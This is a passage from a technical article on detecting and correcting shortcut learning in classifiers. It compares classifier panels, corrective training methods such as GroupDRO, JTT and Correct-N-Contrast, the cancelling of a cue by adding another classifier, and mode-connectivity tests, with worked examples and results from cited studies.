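If one classifier in the panel is flawed, the panel still prevents the false negative alignment that this classifier would produce alone. The median does this better than the mean. In the second row, the mean is 0.2, which would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the sound "cow" classifier responds a little to beaches. The median is 0, and it would still be 0 with two flawed classifiers.

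A panel helps more when its classifiers' flaws are independent. If each of five "beach" classifiers has an independent 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least three are flawed is about 6%. If all five datasets come from the same coast, where cattle roam the sand, the classifiers are probably all sound or all flawed, and the chance stays at 20%. In the last two rows, the panel is unanimous, and an auditor would approve the "cow" classifier that relies on beaches and reject the one that doesn't.

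### When every dataset has the same cue

Many real chest X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) also show a drain, because doctors often insert one as treatment. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on a public collection, CheXpert, and tested them on both CheXpert and another collection, NIH-CXR14. With 24,000 training images, the AUC on CheXpert was 0.85 when every collapsed lung in the test set had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On NIH-CXR14, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66. They also cite an earlier network trained on NIH-CXR14, which scored 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without.

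A panel with one classifier from each collection would therefore probably agree about drains. Adding a third hospital wouldn't help if its doctors treat the condition the same way. Part of the gap may instead arise because severe collapses are easier to see and may be more likely to get a drain.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a comparison in which six newer CLIP-based models also did better on X-rays with drains. In their own test of probes on one of these models, the gap was only 0.03 (0.84 against 0.81). But the drain labels for X-rays without a collapsed lung came from an automatic detector trained only on X-rays with a collapsed lung. Of five images that they inspected, three were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they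 suggest that the detector's labels were questionable.

Disagreement within a panel is also hard to interpret, because the datasets may define the label differently. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, trained networks for the same diagnoses on several public datasets and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Networks trained on the same dataset from different random starts had kappas between 0.75 and 0.86, a sensible ceiling for agreement between networks trained on different datasets. Across datasets, some networks disagreed even though they performed well, and some that performed poorly agreed.

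Cohen, Hashir and colleagues attribute this mainly to the labels and recommend naming each output after its source dataset, such as "NIH Pneumonia". *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports their suspicion. Two radiologists reviewed 120 images from two collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. An outlier in a panel may therefore have learned a different definition of the disease rather than a different cue.

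### Changing the reference's training data

For false negative alignment, Cohen and colleagues recommend varying the downstream classifier's training data. Suppose the flawed "beach" classifier learned from photographs in which cattle appeared on every beach and nowhere else. We add photographs of empty beaches and of cattle on grass, then retrain the same network. If its formula is now 0.1 + 0.8s, its relative change for the "cow" classifier that uses beaches goes from 0 to −1. Only the training data changed, so the first version must have failed to detect the beach. Adding photographs of cattle on ten more coasts instead would leave the score at 0.

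The same approach could show whether the relative change of 0.25 that remained on Waterbirds after GroupDRO comes from the background or from a "water" classifier that responds to birds. If we trained the "water" classifier on the same backgrounds without any birds and the relative change stayed at 0.25, reliance on the background would be the more likely explanation. If it fell towards 0, the shared feature was probably part of the bird.

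Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, use a panel of networks to find a cue that nobody has named. Their method, CHORD, looks for pictures that lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own:

d = ‖z − μ_own‖² − ‖z − μ_other‖² > 0

where z is the picture's representation and the μs are the class averages. Take the cow neuron of ±1 and the grass neuron of ±√10 from earlier, and suppose that 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the other pictures show sand. For a cow on sand, the squared distance is 36.1 to the "cow" average and 4.1 to the "no cow" average, so the picture is an outlier.

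CHORD collects candidate outliers from each network in the panel and tests them in the network to be corrected. It shrinks the neurons that separate the outliers from the rest of their class and keeps the outliers that return to the right class, as the cow on sand does when the grass neuron shrinks. It then retrains the last layer with extra weight on these pictures. On four standard benchmarks, CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy among the compared methods that don't need labels for the cue. It does need the data to include some pictures that break the pattern, such as cows on sand, because otherwise there are no outliers to find.

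### Scores before and after corrective training

If relative change measures reliance on a cue, it should fall when training reduces that reliance. Cohen and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with GroupDRO and JTT, and on faces with GroupDRO and FLAC. FLAC pulls together the representations of pictures that have the same label but differ in a sensitive attribute, and pushes apart those that share the attribute but differ in the label. For the faces, the label was "blond hair" and the attribute was "male".

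| Label and method | Reference | Relative change, ordinary → corrected | AUC, ordinary → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, GroupDRO | water | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.92 |
| Waterbird, JTT | water | 0.35 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| Blond hair, GroupDRO | male | −0.052 → 0.025 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Blond hair, FLAC at medium strength | male | −0.081 → −0.039 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Blond hair, FLAC at full strength | male | −0.081 → −0.051 | 0.77 → 0.92 |

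The AUC covers only pictures where the cue conflicts with the label, such as blond men and non-blond women. A classifier that relied only on the cue would score 0 rather than 0.5, so the AUC is a second measure of reliance on the cue.

The table covers eight classifiers in three training set-ups. Within each set-up, the classifiers rank in the same order by size of relative change as by AUC. Random rankings would match in all three with a probability of 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1/72, so the agreement is probably not luck. But the results for the two strengths of FLAC differ by about as much as the reported uncertainty, and eight classifiers are too few to establish how large a fall should count as success.

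JTT usually works better than it did here. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.6% to 83.8% in *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) and from 79.0% to 80.8% in *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026). The classifier that Cohen and colleagues tested may have come from a bad run, and the higher relative change correctly flagged it. I think this is the best argument for the test, because we learn little about a classifier from knowing that its developer used a corrective method.

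Results for the methods vary too. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods with little data and very strong cues. The validation sets contained too few images that broke the link between cue and class to be reliable for choosing settings. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds counterfactual images to the training data, was the most consistent method.

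### A lower score and a cue that remains

A fall in relative change doesn't prove that the cue is gone, or even that the classifier relies on it less. Suppose the "waterbird" output has sensitivity u to the bird and v to the water, and the "water" output has sensitivity 1 to the water and none to the bird. If the decoder can change bird and water separately, then for small edits

relative change ≈ v / (u² + v²)

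With u = v = 1, the score is 0.5. If training doubles u but not v, the score falls to 0.2, even though changing the background still changes the output as much as before. If a classifier uses only the water (u = 0), doubling v from 1 to 2 halves its score from 1 to 0.5. Changing only the background in the test pictures would reveal both problems.

The cue can also remain in the representation after the classifier has stopped using it. Deng and colleagues froze networks trained to recognise blond hair and gave each a new last layer, trained on the original data, in which blond men are rare. They then measured accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and sex:

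| Network | Its own last layer | New last layer, biased data | Probe for "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| GroupDRO with an added penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

An ordinary network with a new last layer scored 40.0%, so by this test GroupDRO had hardly changed the earlier layers. The penalty in the second row is the squared distance between the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. The penalty helped, but the probe could still often recover the attribute.

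Deng and colleagues stress that neither the new last layer nor the probe shows what GroupDRO's own last layer uses. The GroupDRO classifier may well ignore the attribute, but the cue could return if someone builds another classifier on the same network. Comparing hidden layers with CKA might also miss most of the correction. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that the labelled attribute may not be the cue the network relies on. If it isn't, a score near 0 for that attribute reveals little about the real cue.

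### Distances between groups

The penalty resembles an older idea. Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance between the representations of pictures that share a label but differ in the cue, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. They proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the following holds for every class:

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C₁ · distance + C₂ · √(8 ln(k/δ) / n)

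Here B is the limit on the size of the last layer's weights, C₁ is how steeply the loss can rise, C₂ is the largest possible loss, k is the number of groups in the class, and n is the size of the smallest group. If the distance is small and the groups are large, no group can do much worse than the average.

The last term matters when a group is rare. With two groups, δ = 0.05 and n = 100, it is 0.54 · C₂, more than half of the largest possible loss. With n = 10,000, it is 0.05 · C₂. The bound also holds in only one direction, because groups can be far apart even when the background doesn't affect the output. For example, if a cow classifier has a grass neuron with values ±√10 and its last layer gives that neuron zero weight, cows on grass and cows on sand are still at least 6.3 apart.

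Correct-N-Contrast uses this result in two stages. It first trains an ordinary classifier, whose predictions stand in for the cue. On Waterbirds, these predictions matched the background 94.7% of the time. It then trains a second network to pull together pictures with the same label but different predictions, and push apart pictures with different labels but the same prediction. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 88.5%, close to the 89.9% of GroupDRO, which needs labels for the background.

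Zhang and colleagues also tried other rules for choosing the pictures. The last two columns are in the study's own units:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Worst-group accuracy | Distance between groups | Information about the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull and push by label only | 62.3% | 6.93 | 4.84 |
| Push apart any different label | 82.2% | 6.22 | 1.60 |
| Push apart any equal prediction | 86.1% | 6.67 | 0.16 |
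| Full method | 88.5% | 6.02 | 0.02 |

Ranking the four networks by how much information their representations carry about the background gives the correct order of worst-group accuracy, but ranking them by the distance between groups doesn't. The third network is more accurate on the worst group than the second, although its groups are further apart. We should be even more careful when comparing these distances across separately trained networks. Deng and colleagues note that doubling all activations quadruples their squared distance, yet the predictions stay the same if the last layer's weights are halved.

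### Cancelling a cue by adding another classifier

The planted eyebrow bias came from adding one classifier's output to another's. Cohen and colleagues also ran this in reverse to remove a cue:

f′(x) = f(x) + β · f_cue(x)

In the "heavy makeup" example, the original edit had also shrunk the lips. Adding the "big lips" output with a negative β produced an edit that removed the makeup and left the lips unchanged.

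They then applied the method to 12 face classifiers, with "big nose" as the cue. To find β for each classifier, they:

1. Made edits that lower the current f′ on a batch of 10 photographs.
2. Measured ψ, the average relative change of "big nose".
3. Replaced β with β − 0.001ψ, with some smoothing over earlier steps.
4. Repeated this until the result on separate validation photographs stopped improving.

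The paper's formula adds ψ, but its text describes subtracting it, and only subtraction would cancel the cue. On held-out photographs, the relative change of "big nose" went from 0.25 to −0.01 for "smiling", from 0.24 to 0 for "male" and from −0.20 to −0.01 for "mouth slightly open".

Cohen and colleagues report that the bias fell considerably for 10 of the 12. They name "attractive" and "big nose" as the exceptions, which is puzzling because "big nose" is the cue classifier itself. For "attractive", the relative change moved away from 0 during training, and they suspect the two classifiers use overlapping features.

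Gradients show why overlap is a problem. Let g and h be the gradients of the target and cue outputs with respect to the latent code. For small edits, the relative change of the cue classifier is 0 when h · (g + βh) = 0, so

β = −(g · h) / (h · h)

If the smile and eyebrow gradients are perpendicular, this gives exactly −0.3 for the planted bias and restores the original "smiling" classifier. In general, it removes the part of g that points along h. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.5, 87% of the target's sensitivity is left. At 0.9, 44% is left, and at 1, the mixture no longer responds to anything the decoder can change. The same β also applies to every photograph. If the cue raises the output in half of them and lowers it equally in the other half, the best β is 0, which leaves the target classifier unchanged.

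Removing one cue can strengthen the link to another. For "pointy nose", the relative change of "high cheekbones" rose from 0.28 to 0.69 and that of "attractive" fell from 0.49 to −0.13, although Cohen and colleagues describe the effect on other relationships as limited. The cue classifier may also use features that we want to keep. Edits that lower the "big nose" output lower the "smiling" output 0.61 times as much, so subtracting "big nose" from "smiling" may remove part of the smile.

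The same method could show what two classifiers use besides a shared cue, although Cohen and colleagues didn't try this. For example, a "cow" classifier might output 0.5 + 0.4c − 0.4s, a "chicken" classifier 0.7 − 0.6s, and a reliable "beach" classifier 0.1 + 0.8s. Adding half of the "beach" output to the "cow" output gives 0.55 + 0.4c, which still responds to cows. Adding three quarters of the "beach" output to the "chicken" output gives 0.775 for every photograph, so the "chicken" classifier used only the beach.

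### Averaging the weights of two networks

If two networks have the same architecture, we can also mix their weights. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two lists of weights and test the networks on the straight line between them:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

There is a barrier between two networks if the loss along the path connecting them rises above the interpolation between the losses at its two ends. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) conjecture that, after allowing for symmetries such as the order of the neurons, a barrier means the two networks use different features.

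One study trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with and without a small box whose position indicated the class. The straight line between the weights of a network that relied on the box and one that had never seen it crossed a loss barrier, even after the networks' neurons were matched, but a curved path without a barrier did exist. The study also further trained networks that relied on the box, using pictures without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the new network usually stayed connected to the old one by a straight line without a barrier and still relied on the box.

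The next table shows accuracy in per cent after further training on 2,500 clean pictures, for networks that had first seen the box in 60% of their training pictures. In the last column, the box stays but the picture comes from another class, and following the box counts as correct:

| Further training | No box | Box in a random place | Box kept, picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
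| Last layer only | 71.6 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

The first and last networks perform almost equally well on clean pictures, but the first still follows the box when one is present. Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based fine-tuning deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the old one, and brings each class's average representations with and without the box closer together. It worked less well on a version of CIFAR-100 with the cue in 90% of the training pictures, where the corrected network still followed the cue in 46% of the swapped pictures.

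A barrier can also appear between networks that compute the same function. For example, in a network with two weights, ŷ = w₂w₁x, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give ŷ = x, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), gives ŷ = 3.025x. Replacing (10, 0.1) with (100, 0.01) raises this to about 25.5x. Reordering neurons can't remove the barrier, because there is only one hidden neuron. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such barriers can be arbitrarily high in larger networks too. Lubana and colleagues think that symmetries other than reordering rarely matter for networks trained in the usual way. Still, *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that networks typically need a shared early stage of training or matched neurons before a straight line connects them. A barrier between two independently trained networks is therefore weak evidence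 that they use different cues.

The test is more convincing for classifiers that start from the same pretrained network. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT-based classifiers trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the last layer. Some had learned to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences shared the same words, so they labeled "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat". Others handled such pairs better. Straight lines between classifiers in the same group had little or no barrier, while lines between the groups had large ones.

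Juneja and colleagues measured these barriers on ordinary validation data, without the special sentence pairs that reveal the shortcut. The barriers can therefore show that two classifiers differ before anyone has identified a cue. They don't show which group uses the shortcut, and two classifiers that share it look as well connected as two that don't use it.

Classifiers that rely on different cues can also be connected. Suppose two last layers share the same frozen network, and one puts all its weight on a shape neuron and the other on a colour neuron. On red triangles and blue circles, every weighted average of the two layers gives the right answer, so there is no barrier between them. On blue triangles, the two classifiers give opposite answers, and their equal average gives a score of 0.
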